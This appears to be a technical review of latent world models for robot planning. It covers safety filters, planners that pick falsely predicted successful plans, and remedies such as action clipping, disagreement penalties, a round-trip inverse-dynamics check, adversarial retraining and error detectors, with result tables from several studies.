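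Seo and colleagues therefore trained five more networks to predict the next latent state. If their predictions differ by more than a set amount, the filter treats the action as a failure. The researchers tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping a block. A trained policy proposed the actions, and each method ran from 1,000 random starting conditions.

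| Filter | Success | Block dropped | Not finished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement check | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The check cut the number of dropped blocks by a third compared with the plain filter, but it replaced 38 percent of the actions, while the plain filter replaced 7 percent. One of Seo and colleagues' variants had a slightly lower failure rate, 18 percent, although they describe the check's rate as the lowest. That variant treated ordinary randomness as a sign of danger and left 28 percent of the trials unfinished.

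They also tested the filters on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks out of a tower. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82 percent of the replays with the plain filter and in 8 percent with the disagreement check. Because every sequence had originally ended in a collapse, these figures do not measure how often a tower would fall in normal play or how often the filter would interrupt a safe move.

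In an extension, the robot halts and asks for help if even the backup action produces too much disagreement. This rule responds to unfamiliar situations, so it might not respond to a closed door that appears in the training data.

### When the predictions agree and are wrong

Several networks can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) gave a simulated driving task a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement between the networks hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle before the filter raised an alarm.

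After every action, their own filter measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and evaluates the least safe latent state within that radius. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

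This method can respond only after an error has occurred. If a planner falsely predicted that a robot would pass through a closed door, the first push would reveal the mistake and the filter could become more cautious before the second, but it would not prevent the first impact. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

One experiment compared four filters on a real Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Each filter was run on replays of 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In the first condition, the recordings resembled the training data. In the second, the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. In the third, the filter received images that were 10 steps old, a delay of about two thirds of a second.

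All four filters prevented many failures in the first condition. With delayed images, the best of the other three prevented only half as many as the new filter. A failure meant that the tomato landed outside the bin, so a filter could prevent one by keeping the tomato in the pan, without completing the throw.

In a separate simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its images, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures. This was partly because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy, which stalled the arm and made those trials safe but ineffective.

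### Filters for random outcomes

A filter can also underestimate danger because it judges an action by its average outcome, as the LeWM planner did on thin ice. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The paper's filter searches for the worst next state that is still plausible according to the training data, and judges the action by it.

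Researchers tested the new filter on a simulated car whose steering command sometimes reversed direction at random. They chose half of the 1,000 test trajectories because those would fail under the worst possible disturbance. The car entered the forbidden area in 11.4 percent of trials with an ordinary filter and 3.8 percent with the new one. However, the new filter mislabelled 3.7 percent of safe states as unsafe, up from 0.6 percent with the ordinary filter. In tests on a Franka arm, the new filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

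### The cost in refused safe actions

A filter that refuses every action is safe but useless, so designers have to decide what share of dangerous actions to let through. Mootz and colleagues limited this share with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses examples held out from training. A classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. The researchers sorted 598 dangerous actions from separate episodes by score and used the 11th lowest score as the threshold. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or just under 2 percent.

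The number of safe actions that the filter blocks depends on the latent state it uses. Mootz and colleagues compared the planner's own latent state, one from a world model trained partly to predict danger, and one from a separate encoder trained only to predict danger.

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block missed |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 30% | 15% |
| Trained jointly for prediction and safety | 32% | 12% |
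| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% |

Each of the three filters missed about 2 percent of dangerous actions overall. But the filter on the planner's latent state missed 15 percent of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block, since this state contains hardly any information about the block. A filter can therefore meet an overall guarantee and still miss a large share of one kind of hazard.

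The guarantee also applies only to actions like the random ones used for calibration. A planner selects its actions and may favour those that a model misjudges. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

They nevertheless tested the filters on the planner, using the 150 maze episodes described above. When a filter rejected an action, the ball braked and the planner searched again. The results for the 109 reachable goals follow.

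| Filter | Goal reached | Ended in a contact | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| On the planner's own latent state | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| On the separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 22% |

The contact column follows from the other two. The filter with the separate encoder left the success rate unchanged and turned most contacts into stops. The filter on the planner's own latent state prevented almost all contacts, but it also stopped the ball on its way to many goals that the ball would have reached safely.

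When the goal is unreachable, stopping is the right result. The same subtraction gives 3 to 5 contacts in the 41 blocked episodes with the separate encoder, down from at least 40 without a filter. In nearly all the other blocked episodes, the planner must have kept proposing actions until time ran out, and the filter braked whenever one looked dangerous. The filter made the failure much safer, but the planner still had no way to report that the goal was unreachable.

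### Unsafe events and missed goals

A reported failure rate can refer to very different events.

| Study | Source of the actions | What counted as a failure | Unsafe event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | CEM with a goal image | Goal missed | No |
| Ren and colleagues | CEM with a goal image | Goal missed | No |
| Mootz and colleagues | CEM with a goal image | Contact with a wall or the block | Yes |
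| Seo and colleagues, simulation | Trained policy | Block dropped | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues, robot | Replayed human commands | Tower collapsed | Yes |
| Cao and Bansal, simulation | Trained policy | Vase knocked over | Yes |
| Cao and Bansal, robot | Replayed recordings | Tomato missed the bin | No |

Whether an action is unsafe depends on the setting. Dropping a block in a simulator is harmless, but dropping glass from a real arm would not be. Missing a bin would be unsafe if the arm were throwing something heavy. In the robot trials with the missing banana, the arm did not move, which was ineffective but safe.

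The counts of unsafe events in the table also don't measure severity. A ball that brushes a wall and a ball that hits it at full speed both count as one contact. For a real arm, the force of the impact and the arm's speed when the planner's prediction turned out to be wrong would matter more than the number of contacts.

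## What reduces false predictions of success

Researchers have tried to prevent false predictions of success by restricting the search, penalizing doubtful plans and retraining the model. Their results also help identify the cause. For example, if limiting the size of actions removes the false predictions, oversized actions probably produced them.

All of these tests use reachable goals, so a remedy succeeds if the planner finds a plan that reaches the goal. When the goal is unreachable, a remedy should lead the planner to the closest attainable outcome and keep the predicted cost high enough to show that the robot will not reach the goal. A remedy that works well for reachable goals may still fail to do this.

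### Limiting the size of actions

The simplest restriction is clipping, which moves any sampled number outside the range of the training data to the edge of that range. Tian and colleagues added it to CEM and again executed single plans without replanning.

| Task | Clipping | Solved by some iteration | Adversarial rate | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | No | 82% | 52% | 39% |
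| Wall | Yes | about 83% | 37% | 52% |
| Cube | No | 76% | 16% | 64% |
| Cube | Yes | about 73% | 16% | 61% |
| TwoRoom | No | 83% | 7% | 77% |
| TwoRoom | Yes | about 71% | 1% | 70% |

The shares solved with clipping can be calculated from the other two columns, because the final plan succeeds on every solved problem that is not lost.

With clipping, the search on Wall found working plans as often as before and lost fewer of them, so oversized actions caused part of the problem. It still lost 37 percent of them. On Cube, where the false plans consist mostly of ordinary actions, clipping did not change the rate.

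The TwoRoom result shows why a low adversarial rate can be misleading. With clipping, the planner solved fewer problems and then lost almost none of them, but its final success rate still fell by 7 points.

When the goal cannot be reached, clipping helps if the commands that produce false predictions of success lie outside the permitted range. This was the case in the earlier example, where the model predicted that only a command of 2 or more would pass the barrier. Clipping does not help if the model predicts that a dot moving at an ordinary speed will pass through a closed door.

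### Stopping the search early

Tian and colleagues also used separate problems to choose a stopping iteration for each task. Stopping there raised success from 39 to 56 percent on Wall and from 64 to 68 percent on Cube, and left it at 77 percent on TwoRoom. The best fixed stopping points for the test problems, chosen with hindsight, gave 56, 68 and 80 percent. On Wall, the model with corrected position data reached 82 percent after the full search, so most of the loss there comes from errors that mislead the planner before success peaks.

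Zhang and colleagues tried to choose when to stop each search individually. They ran the predictor several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the predictions disagreed. They stopped the search when disagreement among the elites rose a set percentage above its lowest value so far. On Cube, a limit of 15 percent raised success from 67.0 to 68.7 percent, still below the 71.3 percent for a search of ten iterations. On PushT, a limit of 30 percent stopped the search after about 12 iterations, and success was only 69.3 percent, compared with 92 to 98 percent without the limit. Four other signals also failed to distinguish the harmful searches on Cube from the harmless ones on other tasks.

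When a goal is unreachable, a developer cannot use the success rate to choose when to stop the search, because it is zero at every iteration. The developer could use the true cost instead, since it still shows when the plans stop getting closer to the goal. A shorter search gives the planner fewer chances to find a plan that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, but it cannot help if the model mispredicts the first candidates.

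### Proposals learned from recordings

A planner can choose among plans that resemble recorded behaviour instead of searching all possible actions. Liu and colleagues trained a network to propose such plans for their three-level planner. Each training example pairs a recorded sequence of actions with the state it reached, which is treated as the goal. During planning, the network turns random noise into 100 or 200 proposals at each level, and the world model selects the one with the lowest predicted cost.

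The method was tested on the simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with three world models and 450 trials per planner. The last column gives the computation per trial, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Planner | Success | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 90 steps | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, not checked by the world model | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 or 200 proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
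| Best of 25 or 100 proposals, after 5 gradient steps each | 89.1% | 5.11 |

The same world models gave much better results when used only to choose between sensible plans. Adding a little gradient search, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, helped further. In a separate test with one of the models, the success rate was 84.0 percent without gradient steps, 94.7 percent with two and 90.7 percent with twenty. The proposals also reduced the share of top-level subgoals inside walls from 2.31 to 0.31 percent.

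The results on their version of Cube provide less evidence about model exploitation. A single proposal solved every trial there without the world model, so the planner no longer depended on the predictions that gradient search had exploited.

*Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) uses learned proposals more loosely. A network estimates actions that lead towards the goal, but these set only the starting mean of a CEM search. CEM can then move away from them, so the method protects less against false plans elsewhere.

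The proposal network has no training examples of unreachable goals, because every recorded sequence reached the state that served as its goal. It still returns a plan for any goal. In front of a closed door, it might well propose an ordinary walk through the doorway. That motion would probably be less erratic than the result of a long search, but if the world model didn't account for the door, the prediction of success would still be false.

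### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

A planner can also search freely but add a penalty for plans on which the model is likely to be wrong. In their 2019 study, Boney and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise from recorded data. It hardly changes a familiar stretch of motion, but pulls an unfamiliar one towards the recordings. The size of that change is the penalty:

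penalized reward = predicted reward − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where x is a short window of measurements and actions, g(x) is the network's output, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all windows in the plan.

On Half-cheetah, the gradient planner failed completely without the penalty but earned an average reward of 12,796 with it, almost as much as CEM with the same penalty. On Cartpole, where the planners had not exploited the model, the penalty made no noticeable difference. Both results support the explanation that unfamiliar plans caused the failures.

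A second network has errors of its own, which a planner could exploit in turn. Boney and colleagues argue that a denoiser avoids this problem because it learns the slope of the data's log-probability:

g(x) − x = σ² ∇ log p(x),

where σ is the spread of the training noise and p is the distribution of the noisy data. But this formula also reveals a weakness. The slope is zero at a peak of the distribution, and it is also zero in the valley between two peaks. If a valve was fully open in half of the recordings and fully closed in the other half, the penalty for a half-open valve would be zero, although the model has never seen one.

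### Penalties for disagreement

Several predictions of the same plan will often differ where the model lacks data. Zhang and colleagues added this disagreement to the cost:

penalized cost = P + wU,

where P is the squared distance from the average predicted end state to the goal, U is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their average, and w is the weight. They used four predictions per plan and ran 5,000 trials for each task and weight.

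| Task | Smaller penalty | Change in success | Larger penalty | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | w = 20 | +2.4 points | w = 50 | +3.3 points |
| Cube | w = 10 | +1.9 points | w = 20 | +1.4 points |
| PushT | w = 3 | +1.4 points | w = 50 | −4.5 points |
| TwoRoom | w = 20 | −4.7 points | w = 50 | −13.4 points |

The gains are small, and no single weight works for every task. Rewarding disagreement with a weight of 50 lowered success by 13 to 78 points, so plans whose predictions disagree tend to be worse. On Wall, scoring each plan with five predictions instead of one raised success after 30 iterations from 35.6 to 50.8 percent, probably because some of the errors cancelled out.

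Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement between five separately trained predictors. Success on Wall rose from 39 to 61 percent, well short of the 82 percent reached with corrected data. If all five predictors learned from the same faulty positions, they probably shared the main error, while their predictions differed where they made other errors.

The same limitation matters for a closed door, because all the networks may agree that a dot will get through.

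Disagreement can also be high along an open path that the training data did not cover, so a penalty on uncertainty cannot distinguish an unfamiliar path from a blocked one. When Zhang and colleagues removed one corner of TwoRoom from the training data, a disagreement penalty raised success in that corner by 20 points with one set of trained models and lowered it by 4 points with another. The corner was reachable, but only through states missing from the training data.

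### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues propose what they call the round-trip check, which goes from a plan's actions to the states predicted from them and back to actions. The return step uses an inverse dynamics model, a small network trained on real recordings to estimate the action between two successive latent states. If the planned movement is 10 units but the network estimates only 6 from the predicted states, the actions and the prediction don't match.

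The check reads back only the sum of the five actions in a block, since two successive predicted states reveal little else about them. Comparing the actions one by one would give an error with two parts:

‖b − a‖² = (1/5)·‖s(b) − s(a)‖² + ‖b⊥ − a⊥‖².

Here a is the planned block, b is the network's estimate, s adds up the five actions, and ⊥ means the actions after subtracting their mean. The second part depends only on how the block divides the movement among its five actions.

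Suppose the predicted states correspond to a total movement of 1, so the network's best estimate is 0.2 for each action. The block (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) adds up to 1, which matches the prediction, but comparing it with the estimate action by action gives an error of 4.8. The block (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) adds up to 2, which does not match, but its error is only 0.2. Comparing single actions would therefore penalize the consistent block 24 times as heavily as the inconsistent one. Comparing sums gives errors of 0 and 1, which ranks the two blocks correctly.

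For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch is the average squared difference between the sums:

r = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where g is now the inverse dynamics model. The planner minimizes

penalized cost = predicted cost + λr, with λ = β · (spread of predicted costs) / (spread of r).

It recalculates both spreads from the current candidates at every iteration. The user sets only β. Tian and colleagues chose β for each task by testing four values on about 50 separate problems.

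The check works when it reverses the model's mistaken preference. Suppose a false plan F has a lower predicted cost than a genuine plan G. The planner will nevertheless choose G if

predicted(G) + λr(G) < predicted(F) + λr(F),

or equivalently, if

λ[r(F) − r(G)] > predicted(G) − predicted(F).

For example, if genuine plan G has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 0.1, and false plan F has a predicted cost of 0.02 and a mismatch of 0.5, the planner chooses G only when λ is greater than 0.08/0.4 = 0.2. The mismatch needs to be larger for false plans than for genuine ones by enough to change the planner's choice, but it doesn't need to identify every false plan.

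### Where the round-trip check helps

The table shows results for the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner introduced earlier. Success refers to the final plan of one search, without replanning.

| Task | World model and planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| Wall | DINO-WM, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
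| Reacher | LeWM, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| Cube | LeWM, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| Cube | LeWM, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| PushT | LeWM, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| PushT | DINO-WM, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
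| PointMaze | DINO-WM, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

For MPPI, the adversarial rate describes the mean plan, while the success columns describe a sampled plan.

The check helped most where the planner had often solved a problem and then lost the solution. On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, it cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. With the check, 80 percent of a difference in predicted cost at iteration 20 was reflected in the actual cost, up from 44 percent. The planner had therefore been selecting plans whose actions did not match their predicted states.

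On Reacher, where the effects of actions within a block do not simply add up, the gain was only 4 points. On PushT with JEPA-WM, success fell by 15 points, or about ten of 67 problems. Tian and colleagues recommend against changing planners that have a low adversarial rate. But that rate is measured on reachable goals, so a planner with a low rate might still need repair for unreachable goals.

With replanning, the check still raised success on Cube from 70 to 81 percent. On Wall it raised success only from 88 to 89 percent, because the standard procedure already uses short searches and lets the robot try again. The check added 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time.

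A longer search can weaken the check. When CEM ran for 60 iterations instead of 30 on Wall, success with the check fell from about 76 to 65 percent. That is still far better than the 28 percent without the check, but the drop suggests that the search can also find false plans that pass it.

### Comparing single actions

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) introduced the idea of adding this kind of mismatch to the planning cost. This is a different team from Seo and colleagues in the previous section. Their method reads back each action the world model received. The paper reports better planning with four world models on six tasks, including moving deformable objects and visual navigation. If a model predicts one state per action, the two methods compare the same quantities.

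Tian and colleagues tested comparing single actions on their models, which predict one state for every five actions. Without replanning, success on Wall was 64 percent, compared with 76 percent for the sums. The corresponding rates were 71 and 79 percent on Cube, and 78 and 81 percent on TwoRoom. With replanning on Wall, comparing single actions lowered success from 88 to 76 percent. They used their own network instead of the original one, so the results show the effect of comparing single actions more than the quality of the full method.

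### Why a blocked path can pass the check

When the goal is unreachable, the best available plan N ends at the smallest attainable cost, D_min. If the model predicts N correctly, the planner prefers it to a false plan F only if

λ[r(F) − r(N)] > D_min − predicted(F).

For a reachable goal, the right-hand side is usually small because a genuine plan also has a low predicted cost. For an unreachable goal, it can be as large as D_min, so the same mismatch may not be enough.

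The barrier example shows a more basic problem. The check compares commands with predicted motion, so it cannot detect a barrier that the world model ignores. Such a model predicts that a command of 1.5 will take the robot to the goal at 1.5. An inverse dynamics model trained on free movement infers a command of 1.5 from that displacement, so the mismatch is zero and the planner chooses the false plan whatever the value of λ.

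The inverse dynamics check might work better when the only obstacle is time. To predict that a slow arm will reach a distant pose in 25 steps, the world model has to predict more movement than the commands would produce. The inverse dynamics model could then infer larger actions than the planned ones. Nobody has tested the check on either kind of unreachable goal.

### Retraining the model

Retraining could remove false predictions at their source. Agrawal and colleagues tested two ways of doing this for gradient search with DINO-WM. Their online training runs the planner in the simulator, records what its plans really do and adds the results to the training data. Their adversarial training needs no simulator. It takes a recorded transition from z to z′ under action a, finds small changes that make the prediction worse, and trains the model to predict z′ anyway:

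minimize over the model: the average of max ‖predictor(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

The maximum is over small changes δ_z to the state and δ_a to the action. The method approximates it with a single gradient step.

| Task | Gradient search, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
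| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

These are success rates with replanning. On PointMaze, adversarial training also reduced the difference between true and predicted cost, while online training did not. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not necessarily the cause. Plots of the PushT cost showed many false minima before adversarial training and a smoother surface afterwards, while online training hardly changed the surface. This supports the earlier argument that small errors with steep slopes can mislead gradient search.

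Smoothing a model does not necessarily make it more accurate. The method changes the action slightly but keeps the training target z′, which is the result of the original action. The model therefore learns to predict nearly the same outcome for slightly different inputs. This removes steep false slopes but adds no information about what the changed action would really do. For example, if a model's predictions have never accounted for a door, the method cannot correct them.

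In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and found that its predictions were worst in rarely visited situations. Three measures of uncertainty, including disagreement between repeated predictions, had rank correlations of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video.

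They then used one of these measures to collect new data. The model predicts the outcomes of several action sequences, and the robot carries out the one whose prediction is most doubtful by that measure. On ten tasks that the model had not seen before, 50 such recordings per task raised the average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325. Recordings of people or trained policies raised it to 0.362, while recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score is an average of only 30 trials, and the planner maximized reward instead of approaching a goal image.

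The two conclusions apply to different situations. Hansen and Wang adapted a model to entirely new tasks whose images it could not reconstruct well, so any relevant data was likely to help. Agrawal and colleagues started with a model already trained on the task and ran a gradient search, which can find steep errors close to familiar data. Better predictions also don't guarantee better plans. When Zhang and colleagues updated a Reacher model during its trials, its error on the new data fell from about 1.1 to 0.63, but success fell by 6.8 points for one version of the model and rose by 2.4 for another.

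Another approach is to train the model on comparisons between the action taken and alternatives, as in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026). In the paper's tests, this brought the planning cost closer to the real consequences of actions.

The most useful recordings for a closed door would probably be failed attempts to pass through it, because they would supply the missing fact that the dot stays where it is. Online training collects this kind of data if the developer includes unreachable goals, though the robot or simulator must first make the attempts. Collecting data where the model is uncertain could miss the door, because a model can be confidently wrong about it.

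Developers could also change the planner's cost function. A learned estimate of the time left to the goal, like the one Singh used in TwoRoom, can account for walls that latent distance ignores. But the planner applies this estimate to the predicted end state. If the model wrongly places the dot on the far side of the door, the estimated time will be short, so the cost will be low.

### Detecting a false prediction

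If a planner still returns false plans, a separate detector might recognize them before the robot moves. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier iteration. They evaluated each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

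| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other measures of unfamiliarity | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The scores fail because nearly all the false plans have predicted end states as close to the training data as a real image would be. This was true of all but one of the false plans on Wall and 95 percent of those on Cube.

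*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) reports much better detection with the same type of model, DINO-WM. Its network learns from real transitions which states can follow the current one. It then estimates how far a predicted state would have to move to become plausible. The network's AUROC was 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze.

The two studies tested different predictions, so their results don't conflict. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues used single-step predictions for recorded actions and labelled the half with the larger errors as wrong. No planner had selected these predictions for looking like the goal. Tian and colleagues used their scores to judge plans that a search had selected because their predicted outcomes looked like the goal. Detecting large errors also differs from detecting plans that will fail, since a plan can succeed despite a large error in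 one step.

The same explanation fits a second apparent conflict. The round-trip check is based on an inverse dynamics model, yet such a model had an AUROC of only 0.49 in the *MEND* tests on Wall. For recorded actions, even a wrong prediction usually agreed with the action that produced it. A long search can find plans whose predictions don't agree with their actions, and the check works by penalizing those plans.

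The *MEND* detector may still help with blocked paths. It checks whether a state can follow from the current one, not just whether the state looks familiar, and it is meant to catch errors such as passing through a wall. It would need training on scenes with closed doors, and it has not been tested on plans from a search. If a developer added its score to the planning cost, the planner could also exploit the detector's errors.

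Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would make many mistakes. If the scores of good and false plans follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector would have to reject about 54 percent of the good plans to catch 90 percent of the false ones. With an AUROC of 0.63, it would have to reject about 79 percent of the good plans.

### Ranking plans and refusing to act

A penalty changes which plan the planner selects, but the planner still returns a plan even when none can reach the goal. Suppose that waiting at the barrier has a predicted cost of 0.25 and no mismatch, while a false plan to pass it has a predicted cost of 0 and a mismatch of 0.5. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the penalized costs are 0.25 and 0.5, so the robot waits at the barrier, which is the best it can do. To report that the goal is out of reach, it also needs a rule that a cost of 0.25 is too high to count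 as arrival.

The penalized cost is a poor basis for such a rule. In the round-trip check, λ depends on how much the current candidates differ. If every candidate's mismatch doubled, λ would halve and the penalized costs would stay the same. The ranking would be unaffected, but a threshold on penalized cost would not reveal that all the plans had become less trustworthy. A designer should set separate limits on the original predicted cost and on the mismatch.

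Tests with reachable goals can provide part of the calibration. If 95 percent of successful plans fall below both limits, the robot will wrongly refuse about 5 percent of similar plans. Tests with unreachable goals are also needed, to measure how many plans for such goals the robot will wrongly accept.

Even a well-chosen limit can stop the robot too soon, because a high predicted cost does not prove that a goal is unreachable. The robot could instead stop only after several executed plans have failed to bring it closer to the goal, much as the arm in the missing-banana trials stopped when doing nothing no longer improved its score. This rule uses real outcomes, so it can detect a lack of progress even when the model falsely predicts success. But it could stop the robot during a necessary detour, and any of the several attempts it allows first could damage the door or the robot.
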